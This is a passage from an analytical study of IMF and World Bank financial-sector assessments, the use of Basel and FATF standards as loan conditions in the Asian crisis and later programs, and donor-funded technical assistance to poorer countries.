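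Germany and the United Kingdom had both taken part in the program by 2003, and Iceland had had a first assessment and a brief follow-up by mid-2005, yet all three had serious banking failures in 2008. Goldsbrough had also warned that FSAPs paid too little attention to how trouble in one country could spread to others, which was the main reason for wanting to examine the United States. An FSAP of the United States might therefore not have prevented the crisis, but a program meant to protect the international system had still not examined the country where the danger was greatest.

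China's first assessment came soon after that of the United States. The IMF and the World Bank carried it out between June and December 2010, according to the IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2011), so it was already under way when the September decision made assessments mandatory for China. IMF (2011) reported that the financial system was robust overall but that vulnerabilities were building up, including rapid credit growth, lending outside the regular banks and the risk of a fall in property prices. Stress tests of the 17 largest commercial banks suggested that most could survive any one of several shocks, but that a combination could severely affect the banking system. The IMF also recommended that the government stop using banks to carry out broad policy goals, which was politically sensitive because the state owns the largest banks.

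The two governments handled publication differently. The United States asked the IMF to release all seven of its detailed assessments in May 2010, before the Board had discussed the main report (IMF 2010). China's main report went to the Board in July 2011 and was published in November. The background assessments followed in April 2012 (IMF 2012).

The United States and China have both had further assessments. Narain, Čihák and Gray (2015) wrote the second stability report on the United States, this time as part of its Article IV surveillance. China had its second assessment in 2017, and the United States had its third in 2020.

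### How coverage changed after 2010

The old gap in coverage has almost closed. Oura and colleagues calculated that the 29 jurisdictions on the mandatory list before its 2021 expansion held 95.3 percent of the world's financial assets. The 63 IMF members assessed three or four times by the end of 2020 held about 80 percent of the world total, while the 78 assessed once or never held about 1 percent.

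The countries that the IMF now assesses most often are mostly rich. About 25 of the 32 jurisdictions on the five-year cycle are high-income economies. A rough calculation shows how little capacity this leaves for everyone else:

assessments needed per year = 32 ÷ 5 + 15 ÷ 10 = 7.9

At 12 to 14 assessments a year, that leaves four to six for the roughly 145 members not on the list. If they all wanted one, each would get it about every 24 to 35 years.

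In practice, many of them do not ask for an assessment. Between 2014 and 2019 the supply of voluntary assessments roughly matched demand, and the IMF usually began planning about a year after a formal request. Since 2017 it has also offered poorer countries a Financial Sector Stability Review, a donor-funded diagnosis that leads to technical assistance. Of the countries that had never volunteered for an FSAP, 26 would qualify for this review.

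This coverage is still unequal, but it is easier to defend than the old kind. A banking collapse in a small, poor country does little damage abroad, so the IMF has less reason to insist on an assessment. But the collapse can do terrible damage at home, and the country may have few other sources of independent advice. A program meant to help each member equally would distribute its assessments quite differently.

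### Whether assessors look equally closely

In the early years, assessors graded rich countries against more standards than they did poor countries. The table uses the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's figures for 84 full assessments in the 2000 to 2004 fiscal years.

| Standard | Advanced economies (19) | Emerging economies (31) | Developing economies (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking supervision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
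| Securities regulation | 100% | 81% | 35% |
| Insurance supervision | 79% | 68% | 18% |
| Payment systems | 79% | 68% | 62% |
| Transparency of monetary and financial policy | 89% | 71% | 74% |
| **Average number of standards per country** | **4.5** | **3.9** | **2.9** |

After teams were told in a 2003 review to be more selective, the averages fell to 4.0, 2.75 and 2.0, according to Goldsbrough. Much of the difference is sensible, since a country with hardly any insurers has little need for a grade on insurance supervision. But assessors always used the Basel Core Principles, so an assessment in a developing country was more likely to consist mainly of a standard written by a small group of countries.

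Although the IMF and World Bank assessed poor countries against fewer standards, they did not spend much less on those countries. Goldsbrough found surprisingly little difference in average cost between advanced, emerging and low-income countries after 2003, even though low-income countries usually have much smaller financial systems.

Candour is harder to measure. The main findings were reasonably candid in 25 cases that the evaluators studied closely, but the wording was often so cautious that some readers called it "Fundese". Some teams avoided testing politically sensitive shocks, such as a government defaulting on its debt. The most serious loss of candour came later, when the IMF's country economists summarised the findings in their Article IV reports.

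The Dominican Republic is the worst example. In 2001 and 2002, an FSAP team found that its banks had too little capital and had set aside too little money for bad loans. The government and the IMF department responsible for the country thought this too severe because the economy was doing well. The team's report to the Board was still fairly blunt, but the Article IV report mentioned progress in reforming the financial system and gave no idea of the danger. In June 2002 the Board followed the Article IV report. Early in 2003 there was a run on one of the largest banks after the discovery of a huge fraud, and the crisis that followed cost between 14 and 17 percent of GDP.

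The FSAP team could not have been expected to find the fraud, and it may already have been too late to prevent the crisis. But the case raises the question of whether the IMF would have softened its message for a richer country. The evidence does not show that the IMF was systematically gentler with rich countries. Japan's government also disagreed with important findings, as Germany's did to some extent, and the IMF repeated them forcefully in its Article IV reports. But it played down financial problems in South Korea and Russia, which were far more powerful than the Dominican Republic. Goldsbrough argues that warnings survived when the FSAP team and the IMF's country economists agreed.

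### American and Uzbek grades

The United States received good grades in 2010, despite the crisis. Assessors found it compliant with 18 of the 25 Core Principles then in force, largely compliant with six, and materially non-compliant with one, the principle on risk management. Uzbekistan was compliant with only 4 of 29 in 2024. The table compares the two countries on six of the nine principles with which Uzbekistan was materially non-compliant.

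| Subject of the principle | United States, 2010 | Uzbekistan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the supervisor | Compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| Capital adequacy | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| Bad loans and provisions | Compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| Interest rate risk | Compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| Banks' reports to the supervisor | Compliant | Materially non-compliant |
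| Supervision of whole banking groups | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

The comparison is imperfect because the Basel Committee revised the principles twice between the two assessments and made them more demanding. The same grade should also be harder to earn in a financial system as complex as the American one. The IMF warned readers about this and noted that no other complex economy had yet had a full review against the 2006 text.

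Some of the differences reflect real differences in supervision. On independence, the assessors in the United States worried that the governance of the regional Federal Reserve banks might leave room for industry influence, but found no evidence of it in practice. In Uzbekistan, outside influence had delayed new rules for banks.

Other American grades look generous. Assessors found the United States largely compliant on credit risk, a grade reserved in their report for "only minor shortcomings". Yet they also concluded that supervisors had failed to prevent a widespread decline in home-loan standards, which had just helped to cause a global crisis. They gave the same grade on market risk despite describing "material weaknesses". The agencies did have detailed rules, strong powers and plans for improvement, which may be why the assessors gave them the benefit of the doubt, but an Uzbek official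 could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

The assessors' backgrounds also differed between countries. The IMF chose three supervisors for the United States: Wayne Byres of the Australian regulator; Nicholas Le Pan, a former vice-chairman of the Basel Committee; and Goran Lind, an adviser to Sweden's central bank and a longtime member of the Committee. IMF and World Bank employees assessed Uzbekistan. Sending very experienced people to the most complicated banking system in the world makes sense, but it also meant that people close to the Committee were grading one of its most powerful members. They were not always lenient, as the grade for risk management shows.

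A poorer country can also be stricter than a country that writes the rules. The United States was still using Basel I, the oldest capital accord, when assessors arrived in 2009. The IMF's *Botswana* (2024) found that Botswana, which belongs to neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF, had largely aligned its capital rules with the Basel framework and set its minimum requirements significantly higher. The same assessment criticised Botswana's regulations on how banks are governed.

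### What a poor grade costs

A critical assessment is more dangerous for a country that depends on foreign currency. Suppose that banks in a small country owe foreign lenders $6 billion within the year, and that the central bank has $4 billion in reserves. If a critical report leads the lenders not to renew their loans, the government must find the other $2 billion and may have to ask the IMF. American banks owe mostly dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create. Oura and colleagues note more generally that central banks without a reserve currency may be unable to contain a shortage of foreign currency, because their reserves limit what they can lend.

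There is little evidence that a poor grade alone has ever started such a run, and few investors use the reports directly. The risk is greatest for a country whose lenders are already nervous. The United States, by contrast, evidently expected little harm when, barely two years after its financial system nearly collapsed, it asked the IMF to publish a report that found severe shortcomings in banks' risk management.

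The evidence that powerful countries ignore more of the advice is weak. In a survey for the 2021 review, authorities in jurisdictions on the mandatory list reported carrying out slightly fewer FSAP recommendations than authorities elsewhere. But when later FSAP teams checked what countries had done, they found slightly lower implementation rates among those not on the list.

Authorities on the mandatory list most often cited technical disagreement as their reason for not acting on a recommendation. The others mostly said that the assessment was too recent or that they lacked the capacity to act. Oura and colleagues proposed that each main report include a short section on the authorities' views, partly to make such disagreements clearer.

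A large country can be justified in disagreeing with an assessment, since its supervisors may know their banks better than a visiting team does. But a government that expects to need an IMF loan will find it harder to reject a recommendation, because the IMF may later make it a condition of the loan. The IMF largely ended the unequal coverage of the early years by making assessments mandatory. It can withhold money from a borrower, but it still cannot make the United States or China act on the results.

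## Rules as conditions of a loan

On 4 December 1997 the IMF approved a loan of about $21 billion to South Korea, but the government could draw only $5.6 billion of it immediately. About $3.6 billion more would become available after a review on 18 December, and $2 billion after another on 8 January. According to IMF (1997), the rest depended on Korea meeting its performance targets and, in some cases, on further reviews.

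Under conditionality, the borrower must carry out agreed policies to receive the next part of the loan. The finance minister and the central bank governor usually sign a letter of intent that sets out the government's promises. IMF staff negotiate the contents beforehand, so the letter includes both reforms the government wanted anyway and others it accepted to get the money.

Some promises carry more weight than others:

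- A prior action is a step the government must take before the Board approves the loan or completes a review.
- A performance criterion is a target with a date. If the government misses it, payments stop unless the Board grants a waiver. Most of these targets are numbers, such as a minimum level of foreign reserves. In the 1990s the IMF also used structural performance criteria, which required a reform, but it dropped them in 2009.
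- A structural benchmark is a reform with a date, but missing it does not stop payments automatically. The Board considers it at the next review, along with the rest of the government's record.

Most letters also contain many promises outside these categories, which a government can break without any fixed consequence.

Conditions differ from advice and from eligibility tests. Suppose IMF economists think a country's bank supervisor is too weak to resist the finance ministry. They might recommend a new law in an FSAP report, which is advice the government can ignore without losing money. A condition would require the government to pass the law by June to receive its next loan payment. An eligibility test would restrict a type of loan to countries whose supervisors are already independent.

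### Thailand and Indonesia

The Basel Committee published its Core Principles in September 1997, after the Asian crisis had begun and more than three years before the IMF and World Bank Boards recognised a list of standards. The IMF's loans to Thailand, Indonesia and Korea therefore show how it used the Committee's texts before it had an official policy on them.

Thailand borrowed first, in August 1997. Its government had already suspended 58 finance companies, many of which had lent heavily to property developers. Under the program, these companies had to submit rehabilitation plans, and in December the government permanently closed 56 of them. These crisis measures were more specific than the Core Principles, which say that a supervisor should be able to close a failing bank but could not specify which Thai companies to close.

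Indonesia asked for about $10 billion. In its letter of intent, dated 31 October, the Government of Indonesia (1997) made four main sets of promises about banks:

- It would close 16 insolvent banks on 1 November and repay their depositors only up to 20 million rupiah each, about $6,000.
- It would give weaker but viable banks 60 days to produce a rehabilitation plan, and close any whose plan the central bank rejected.
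- It would merge or partly privatise state banks and have international firms audit them.
- It would improve the laws on banking and bankruptcy, and strengthen bank regulation and enforcement "in line with the Basle Committee's Core Principles".

Only the last of these cited a club's standard, and little money depended on it. The letter's annex listed the structural performance criteria and benchmarks, such as closing banks that lacked an acceptable plan and raising electricity prices by 30 percent. None mentioned Basel.

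The letter also required banks to hold capital of 9 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1997 and 12 percent by the end of 2001. Both figures were higher than the 8 percent in the Basel capital accord. But the 12 percent target came from Indonesia's central bank, which had announced it in February 1997, before the crisis, according to a 2003 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office.

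The government closed the 16 banks four days before the IMF's Board met to consider the loan, so the closures worked much like a prior action. They went badly. The capped repayments covered 93 percent of the accounts in the closed banks but only 20 percent of the money. Depositors at other banks correctly believed that many of those banks were in a similar state. A team from the IMF, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank had judged 34 banks insolvent, 26 of them private. The central bank said it could not legally close ten of the private ones because it had already agreed to rehabilitate them, and it kept their names secret.

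President Suharto's family made matters worse. Three of the closed banks had links to the family, and one of Suharto's sons moved the business of one to another bank. The finance minister had promised to close any bank that became insolvent, but then said under pressure from Suharto that there would be no more closures. By the end of November, two-thirds of Indonesia's 222 banks had suffered runs. About $2.7 billion in rupiah deposits moved to state, foreign and large private banks, and about $2 billion in dollar deposits left the banking system.

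The central bank kept the weak banks open by lending to them. By mid-1998 it had lent 144 trillion rupiah, and state auditors concluded that recipients had misused 82 trillion of it. The IMF's evaluators thought this figure was probably too high, because the auditors treated every breach of central bank rules as fraud. But they had no doubt that bank owners had stripped assets from their own banks and that the lending had helped finance capital flight.

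Enoch, Baldwin and colleagues, in an IMF staff paper, blamed long delays in carrying out the bank strategy for an "explosion" in the cost of rescuing the system. Many IMF staff later believed the critical mistake was not guaranteeing all deposits in November. The evaluators were less sure, because in November rupiah deposits were mostly moving between banks rather than leaving the banking system, and by May 1998 the public had lost confidence in the whole political system, which no deposit guarantee could have restored. They found that a second round of closures, in April 1998, went better. This time the government guaranteed every deposit, applied the same criteria to all banks and explained its actions to the public.

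By June 1998 the IMF listed the closure of the 16 banks and the payments to their small depositors as done. The promise on the Core Principles was much harder to carry out. The IMF's evaluators found that Indonesia had reasonable banking rules before the crisis but did not enforce them. Better rules could do little while the president protected the banks that broke them. In 1993 the central bank's head of supervision lost the job after trying to limit how much the largest private bank, which had close political connections, could lend to related companies.

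### Korea and the 8 percent ratio

Korea's program relied much more on a club's standard. When the IMF approved the loan, Korea agreed to restructure or recapitalise every bank that did not meet the Basel Committee's capital standards. *Korea Letter of Intent, December 24, 1997* (Government of Korea, 1997) set a deadline of 15 May 1998 for commercial banks that fell short to submit plans for restoring their capital. The authorities later brought the deadline forward to 30 April.

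The rules for merchant banks, which had borrowed heavily abroad, were even more specific. In a letter of February 1998 published by the IMF, the government said each merchant bank must reach a capital ratio of 4 percent by the end of March, 6 percent by the end of June and 8 percent, the Basel I minimum, by June 1999.

A merchant bank with capital of 3 and risk-weighted assets of 100 could reach a capital ratio of 6 percent by raising another 3 from investors or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to 50, mainly by lending less. Few investors wanted to put money into Korean merchant banks in early 1998, so the deadlines gave the banks a reason to stop lending when many healthy companies could not get credit, as the government acknowledged in May. Giving the merchant banks until mid-1999 to reach the full 8 percent reduced this pressure but did not remove it.

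The February letter contained five structural performance criteria. One required the government to finish judging the plans of the remaining 20 merchant banks and suspend the banks whose plans failed. Another required it to finish judging the weak commercial banks' plans. The other three covered foreign banks' subsidiaries, a law to write down shareholders' stakes in failed banks, and a new unit to manage bank restructuring. The plans had to show how each bank would reach the Basel ratio, although none of the five criteria mentioned Basel. The next payment therefore depended partly on whether the government had applied a standard that Korea, not yet a member of the Basel Committee, had no part in writing.

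The Core Principles came in later and more gently. In its *Korea Letter of Intent, May 2, 1998*, the Korean government promised draft rules that would bring Korea "closer to international best practice" as the Core Principles defined it. Banks would have to judge loans by the borrower's future ability to repay as well as past payments, and classify any loan more than 90 days overdue as substandard or worse. Most of the new rules were to take effect in January 1999, a year or more after the emergency closures.

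The table shows the main commitments on banks and finance companies in the three programs.

| Country | Commitment | Crisis measure or lasting reform | Club standard cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Review the suspended finance companies and close those that cannot recover | Crisis measure | None |
| Indonesia | Close 16 banks and repay small depositors | Crisis measure | None |
| Indonesia | Close weak banks without an acceptable plan | Crisis measure | None |
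| Indonesia | Strengthen regulation and enforcement | Lasting reform | Basel Core Principles |
| Korea | Suspend insolvent merchant banks | Crisis measure | None |
| Korea | Restructure banks with too little capital | Both | Basel capital accord |
| Korea | Combine the supervisory agencies | Lasting reform | None |
| Korea | Tighten rules on bad loans, trust accounts and securities | Lasting reform | Basel Core Principles |

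Korea carried out much of this quickly. By the end of January 1998 the government had closed ten merchant banks and taken control of two large commercial banks, Korea First Bank and Seoul Bank. Twelve of the remaining commercial banks reported capital below 8 percent and had to submit plans. The combined supervisor, the Financial Supervisory Service, opened on 1 January 1999, and by then the government had agreed to sell a majority stake in Korea First Bank to an American-led group, according to the IMF.

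These reforms probably helped to end the panic only indirectly. Korea's first program failed within three weeks, largely because investors doubted that it had enough money behind it. Twelve countries were expected to supply more than $20 billion extra if Korea needed it, but they had told the IMF only that they were "prepared to consider" doing so. Confidence began to return after foreign banks agreed to extend their short-term loans, which stopped the outflow. The closures and capital rules probably helped to persuade those banks that Korea was serious.

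### Whether the IMF asked for too much

In January 1998 Indonesia signed a second, much longer program, often known as the 50 points. It required the government to end monopolies in cloves and other goods and to cancel a national car project involving one of Suharto's sons. It also set conditions on oranges and other foods.

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, made the best-known case against such conditions that year. He argued that the IMF should help a country regain access to foreign lenders and leave other reforms, however desirable, to the country's own political system. Before imposing a condition, he argued, the IMF should ask whether the country needs the reform to borrow abroad again, whether the reform interferes unnecessarily with a sovereign government, and whether the IMF would demand the same of a large European country.

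Stanley Fischer, then the IMF's second-in-command, replied that Feldstein had left out the question of whether the program dealt with the causes of the crisis. If weak banks and close ties between banks, companies and governments had helped to cause it, lending without reform would risk another. Lawrence Summers, then deputy secretary of the US Treasury, likewise argued that Asia's problems lay more in the private sector than in government budgets, so the usual spending cuts would not solve them.

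Conditions based on the Basel texts do fairly well on Feldstein's questions. Foreign banks were unlikely to lend again to Korean banks that might be insolvent. The large European countries had helped write the 8 percent ratio and already applied it to their own international banks. Other conditions do worse. Korea had to combine its supervisory agencies, although the Core Principles do not require a single supervisor and the United States had several. It also had to phase out a set of import restrictions by June 1999, six months earlier than it had promised at the World Trade Organization. That change may have been good for Korean consumers, but it was unlikely to reassure a bank deciding in December 1997 whether to renew a loan.

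The IMF's evaluators accepted part of the criticism of the Indonesian program. They found that the long list of reforms distracted attention from the most urgent problems, which were bankrupt banks and bankrupt companies. They also found that the program failed to impress markets because it did not deal with both problems at once. Some of the pressure for a longer list had come from the IMF's largest members, where politicians would not support a big loan that ignored corruption in Indonesia. Suharto signed the January letter in public but reportedly told advisers that he would "wage a guerrilla war against the IMF". By February, IMF staff were reporting that people close to the president were undermining all the reforms in areas such as cloves, palm oil and wood.

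But the evaluators rejected the claim that these conditions had caused the collapse. The November program, which had far fewer conditions and mostly vague dates for them, had already failed, mainly because the government did not carry out the bank restructuring or control the money supply. Some of the reforms also worked. Ending the monopolies substantially raised the prices farmers received for major crops, and after a new cabinet persuaded Suharto in March that there was no alternative, the government began carrying out more of the program.

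This verdict is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Feldstein's main point. A reform can be good for a country and still be a poor condition for an emergency loan, because every extra condition uses up political support and the attention of a few overworked officials. Boediono, a senior Indonesian official, thought things might have gone differently if the IMF had focused on matters such as bank restructuring.

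The IMF moved some way towards this view. In September 2002 its Board adopted guidelines on conditions. Each condition should be critical to achieving the program's goals or monitoring its progress, or necessary to carry out specific provisions of the IMF's treaty. Staff must give a fuller explanation for any condition outside the IMF's core areas. The guidelines made conditions on cloves harder to justify, but not conditions on bank supervision, because the financial system is a core area.

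### Proposals to make the standards themselves a condition

The conditions in all three Asian programs required particular steps, but no government had to comply with the Core Principles as a whole to get its money. Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, wanted to go further. In a November 2001 speech in New York, which Schneider quotes, he proposed that, over time, implementing the codes "should be a condition of IMF and World Bank support".

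Neither the IMF nor the World Bank made following the standards a general condition of its loans. According to *Developing global standards*, both Boards considered and rejected more direct ways of enforcing them, and chose to rely on publicity and on pressure from markets, citizens and other governments. Horst Köhler, then the IMF's managing director, argued that countries were already finding that meeting standards lowered their borrowing costs. Later reviews gave little support to this claim, since few investors read the assessment reports.

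Brown's proposal also had a practical weakness. A condition has to be clear enough for the Board to decide whether the government has met it. The Core Principles then had 25 parts, which were graded separately, and there was no overall pass mark. If a country had been largely compliant with 20 and materially non-compliant with five, the Board would have had to decide how many failures justified stopping a loan, possibly in the middle of a crisis. The poorest countries usually had the weakest supervisors, so they would have been the most likely to lose the money.

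The IMF had already made standards part of an eligibility test. In 1999 it created the Contingent Credit Line, which let a country with sound policies arrange a loan in advance in case a crisis elsewhere spread to it. To qualify, a country had to show, among other things, progress towards meeting international standards, including the Basel Core Principles. No country applied, and the IMF let the facility lapse in November 2003. Governments feared that applying would suggest they were in trouble, and that losing access later would look even worse.

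The standards were probably not the main obstacle, because a country that feared the signal would have stayed away whatever the requirements. But the episode shows that eligibility tests influence only governments that want what is on offer. The IMF's later Flexible Credit Line, created in 2009, has attracted users such as Mexico and Poland. Its criteria include effective financial-sector supervision, which the IMF judges as part of an overall assessment without requiring a particular grade.

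The World Bank has a less visible way of linking money to the quality of government. It scores poor countries on their policies and institutions, and the score helps determine how much cheap lending each one receives. *Developing global standards* reports that governance accounts for 68 percent of the final score. A country with a low score receives less money but need not make any specific promise, so the score is neither a loan condition nor a simple eligibility test. Better financial regulation can raise a country's score, but the score does not test compliance with the clubs' standards.

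### From assessment to condition

The Boards refused to make standards a general condition, but staff still turned individual FSAP findings into conditions. In its review of the FSAP's first pilot, the IMF's Board had asked that lending programs reflect the main findings. If staff did this routinely, a government that volunteered for an assessment would be giving them findings to use as conditions in its next loan agreement.

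Conditions on financial matters became more common. Goldsbrough reports that programs contained an average of 3.2 per year in 1995–2000 and 5.4 in 2001–03. Their share of all structural conditions rose from about 23 to 31 percent. The FSAP began in 1999, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the increase.

To test this, Goldsbrough's team took all 93 IMF programs approved between 1995 and 2003 and counted the conditions on financial matters in each. In 23 cases the country had undergone an FSAP in the two years before the program started. The team also used an index of how far each government had freed its financial system from controls, such as fixed interest rates and orders to lend to favored industries. The index runs from 0 (heavily controlled) to 1 (fully liberalised). Their estimate was:

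expected number of conditions = exp(2.01 + 0.54L + 1.39F − 2.99FL)

Here L is the liberalisation index, and F is 1 if the country had a recent FSAP and 0 if it did not. To find the effect of an FSAP, compare the two cases at the same level of L. An FSAP multiplies the expected number of conditions by:

exp(1.39 − 2.99L)

This equals 1, meaning no effect, when L is about 0.46. An FSAP is associated with more conditions when L is below that level and fewer when L is above it. At 0.65, the average for countries with a recent FSAP, the formula gives a little over 40 percent fewer conditions. Goldsbrough suggests that IMF staff who understood an open financial system better saw less need to impose conditions on it.

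The evidence that FSAPs led to more conditions in heavily controlled systems is weak. None of the 23 programs with a recent FSAP was in a country that scored below 0.42, and at that level the formula gives only about 14 percent more conditions. Any larger increase is extrapolated to countries outside the data. Governments also chose whether to have an FSAP, and those that volunteered may have been more willing to reform without being told to. The statistics therefore do not support the fear that an assessment usually leads to more conditions, but they cannot rule out that it would in a particular country.

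Counting conditions also doesn't show whether they came from the assessment, so Goldsbrough's team compared FSAP recommendations with later conditions in seven countries. The two matched well in Cameroon, the Dominican Republic and Ghana, partly in Sri Lanka and Bulgaria, and hardly at all in Brazil and Jordan. Bulgaria's program set conditions on failed banks and privatisation but none on the important weaknesses the FSAP had found in bank supervision. Brazil's program concentrated on selling the remaining state-owned banks, although the FSAP assessors had considered it more urgent to restructure the large federal banks and improve supervision.

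These omissions matter because the Core Principles are mainly about supervision. Conditions about selling a bank or passing a law are easier to write because everyone can see whether they have been met. It is much harder to establish, before the next payment is due, whether supervisors have become more willing to challenge a powerful banker.

The FATF's rules are easier to turn into loan conditions, because many of them require a specific law. In Pakistan's 2019 program, the IMF set a structural benchmark for stronger measures against money laundering, which was meant to help the country leave the FATF's grey list. But the FATF, not the IMF, decides when a country has done enough, and it kept Pakistan on the list until October 2022.

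Ukraine's 2023 program included a narrower condition. In November 2022 the Ukrainian parliament had limited the extra checks banks must make on politicians and senior officials to three years after they leave office. Under the FATF standard, which sets no time limit, banks should judge the risk each person poses. The IMF required Ukraine to restore the checks in line with that standard by the end of September 2023, and parliament did so in October. Ukraine was not a member of the FATF, and many of its legislators had a personal interest in keeping the time limit.

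## Paid help as an inducement

Many governments that don't need a loan still adopt standards written by a small group of countries. The IMF and the World Bank can make adoption easier for them through technical assistance, which other governments usually pay for.

An inducement is an offer that makes adopting a standard cheaper and takes nothing away from a government that declines. By contrast, a government that misses a loan condition may lose a payment it expected.

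An inducement can still change what a country does. Suppose a country needs a law on failing banks. It could write its own, which would suit its small banking system better, or adopt the international standard, which would take less work. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| | Own law | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the country | 1,000 | 700 |
| Cost of drafting and training | 600 | 400 |
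| Net benefit without help | **400** | 300 |
| Net benefit if donors pay 300 towards the standard only | 400 | **600** |
| Net benefit if donors pay 300 towards either | **700** | 600 |

Without help, the government writes its own law. If donors pay only towards adopting the standard, that becomes the better choice. The country gains 200 from the offer and nobody has forced it to accept, but it ends up with the law that suits it less well. The offer changes the government's choice only because donors tie the money to the standard. If they paid the same amount towards either law, the government would still write its own.

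Other pressures often accompany the offer of help. According to the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III Sixth Annual Report* (2026), its trust fund against money laundering has a budget of $696,000 for countries in the FATF's listing process and $214,000 for supporting loan conditions. A government in either position can safely refuse the help, but it may face consequences if it refuses the reform.

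### How the money reaches a central bank

The Financial Sector Stability Review, the IMF's diagnosis for poorer countries, shows the whole sequence, because one trust fund can pay for every stage. The IMF introduced it to strengthen technical assistance after the FSAP had come to focus more on surveillance, as Oura and colleagues explain. The IMF's *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025) on the fund describes the main stages:

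1. A donor signs an agreement with the IMF and pays into the Financial Sector Stability Fund. The IMF charges a 7 percent management fee.
2. A steering committee of donors and the IMF meets once a year to approve the work plan.
3. An IMF team reviews how well a country's authorities can detect and handle threats to its financial system. It also checks the quality of the country's financial statistics.
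4. The IMF turns the gaps it found into a plan, with the most urgent work first, and agrees it with the authorities.
5. Experts visit for short periods, and sometimes an adviser works inside the central bank for a year or more. They help to draft rules, write manuals and train staff.
6. The central bank adopts the new rules, or parliament does if they require a law.

The recipient government can stop the process at several points, but it has no seat on the committee that approves the spending.

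The same IMF department carries out the review and runs most of the help that follows. In the FSAP's early years, the IMF tried to separate the two. Goldsbrough reported in 2006 that the leader of an FSAP team could not later provide technical assistance to the same country, a rule meant to discourage assessors from creating demand for their own advice. Some officials disliked the rule because they lost people who already knew their country. The newer review provides more continuity but does less to prevent the department from finding problems that it would like to be paid to solve.

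### Three funds

Donors launched the first large fund of this kind, the Financial Sector Reform and Strengthening Initiative (FIRST), in April 2002. International Information Programs, a US government news service, reported at the time that IMF and World Bank assessments had identified problems in more than 60 countries, but many of those countries lacked the money or expertise to act on the advice. Donors set up FIRST to give them grants. By June 2005 it had committed an average of about $176,000 to each of 165 projects, going by the figures in the World Bank's *Financial Sector Reform and Strengthening Initiative Annual Report 2005*.

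The IMF set up its trust fund against money laundering in 2009, and the Financial Sector Stability Fund followed in November 2017.

| | FIRST | Money laundering fund, Phase III | Financial Sector Stability Fund, Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2002 to June 2005 | Since 2020 | November 2017 to December 2024 |
| Donors | Several, including Switzerland | 12 | 9 |
| Money | $29 million committed | $37.8 million pledged | $28.8 million received |
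| Countries | 55 | 73 by August 2024 | 26 reviewed, 5 of them with other funding |
| Who oversees it | A governing council that includes the IMF and World Bank | A steering committee that includes the donors | A steering committee of donors and the IMF |

These sums are small for the number of countries involved. The stability fund's largest country program, in Sierra Leone, cost $1.3 million over several years.

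Cuts in other aid programs have increased demand for the IMF's help. In *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism Thematic Fund*, an evaluation that the IMF commissioned, Oomes, Corte Coi and colleagues (2025) noted that the United States had recently pulled out of various programs against corruption and money laundering. The IMF reported in May 2026 that other providers, particularly UN agencies, were struggling to raise money and that more countries were turning to the IMF as a result.

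The money laundering fund is not short of money. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and others added to their contributions in the year to April 2026. Spending still fell from $7.1 million to $4.3 million, partly because IMF staff were busy helping countries outside the fund and partly because the IMF had trouble filling two regional adviser posts. The fund is due to close in April 2027, and the IMF plans to replace it with one that also covers corruption.

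The stability fund was in a weaker position in April 2025, when it had secured $20.7 million for its second phase, about half of its $40 million target. China, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia, Sweden and Switzerland had signed up again and South Korea had joined, but Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the European Investment Bank had not yet committed. The IMF expected the money to last until April 2027. FIRST seems to have become less prominent. The IMF's *Phase I Key Achievements Report* (2025) mentions a different partnership, Finance for Development, when it describes how the IMF coordinates this work with the World Bank.

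### A new department in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The Democratic Republic of Congo belongs to neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF. The IMF's review of the country's financial system, published in September 2022, found that the central bank had no explicit mandate to deal with risks to the system as a whole and no department to study them. Its rules and its bank inspections were out of date. These gaps were especially dangerous because much of the country's banking is in dollars, which the central bank cannot create.

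The IMF and the central bank agreed on a work plan in March 2023. One adviser was based at the central bank and worked on risks to the whole financial system, and another, from the IMF's regional center for Central Africa, worked on bank supervision. In 2024 the central bank opened a Financial Stability Department. The advisers also helped revise the law on the country's Financial Stability Committee, which the new department supports. Across its two phases, the stability fund had spent about $1.1 million on the country by April 2025.

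The central bank also began to align its rules on capital, liquidity and lending to related parties with Basel III. The IMF says the bank adopted "simplified approaches where necessary", so the advisers did not insist on the full text.

However, the country was also borrowing from the IMF. Its loan program included better financial supervision as a structural benchmark, along with a government promise to carry out the review's recommendations. The advisers made the reform cheaper, but the loan also discouraged delay, so the case cannot show what the advisers would have achieved alone. This combination is common, as more than half of the 26 reviews took place in countries that already had an IMF loan program or entered one within three years.

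The account of this success also comes from a report the IMF wrote for its donors. It shows that the department exists, but not yet that the department has changed how the central bank treats risky banks.

### What evaluators found

In the early years, most governments got little help after an assessment. Goldsbrough's team found that the IMF's assistance following FSAPs grew from about one person-year in fiscal year 2000 to nearly 15 in 2005, less than a fifth of all the assistance the responsible department provided. Of the 25 countries the team studied closely, 14 received IMF help with their financial sectors. In 12 of those, the help broadly matched the FSAP's recommendations, but many FSAPs had listed so many priorities that a match was easy to achieve.

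Other donors did less. Only 13 percent of the authorities surveyed agreed that they had received support from other donors or international financial institutions to carry out the recommendations. Secrecy was part of the problem, because donors generally saw only the published reports, often too late to plan around them. Even FIRST, which existed to follow up on FSAPs, had difficulty getting the information it needed. When Goldsbrough asked authorities where the FSAP had been least useful, close to 60 percent of those who answered chose identifying their technical assistance needs.

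The Financial Sector Stability Review deals with much of this, since its main product is a plan for assistance. According to the IMF's summary, an external evaluation in 2023 concluded that the fund that finances the review had performed well and should continue. The evaluators wanted projects to better reflect how long reforms take and how much help an agency can absorb. The IMF responded by limiting most new projects to two or three subjects. The obstacles it listed include high staff turnover and governments that were reluctant to share data.

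Oomes and colleagues scored the anti-money-laundering fund highest on relevance and lowest on sustainability, meaning whether the results would last. In agencies with few skilled staff, the people the IMF had trained often left. The evaluators studied five projects closely and saw room to involve the recipients more in two of them. Some officials felt left out of the planning, and in one country officials did not consider all the activities equally relevant or urgent. In another country, advisers trained central bank staff who were already quite capable and reviewed rules that already largely complied, although the country had several money laundering problems that were more serious.

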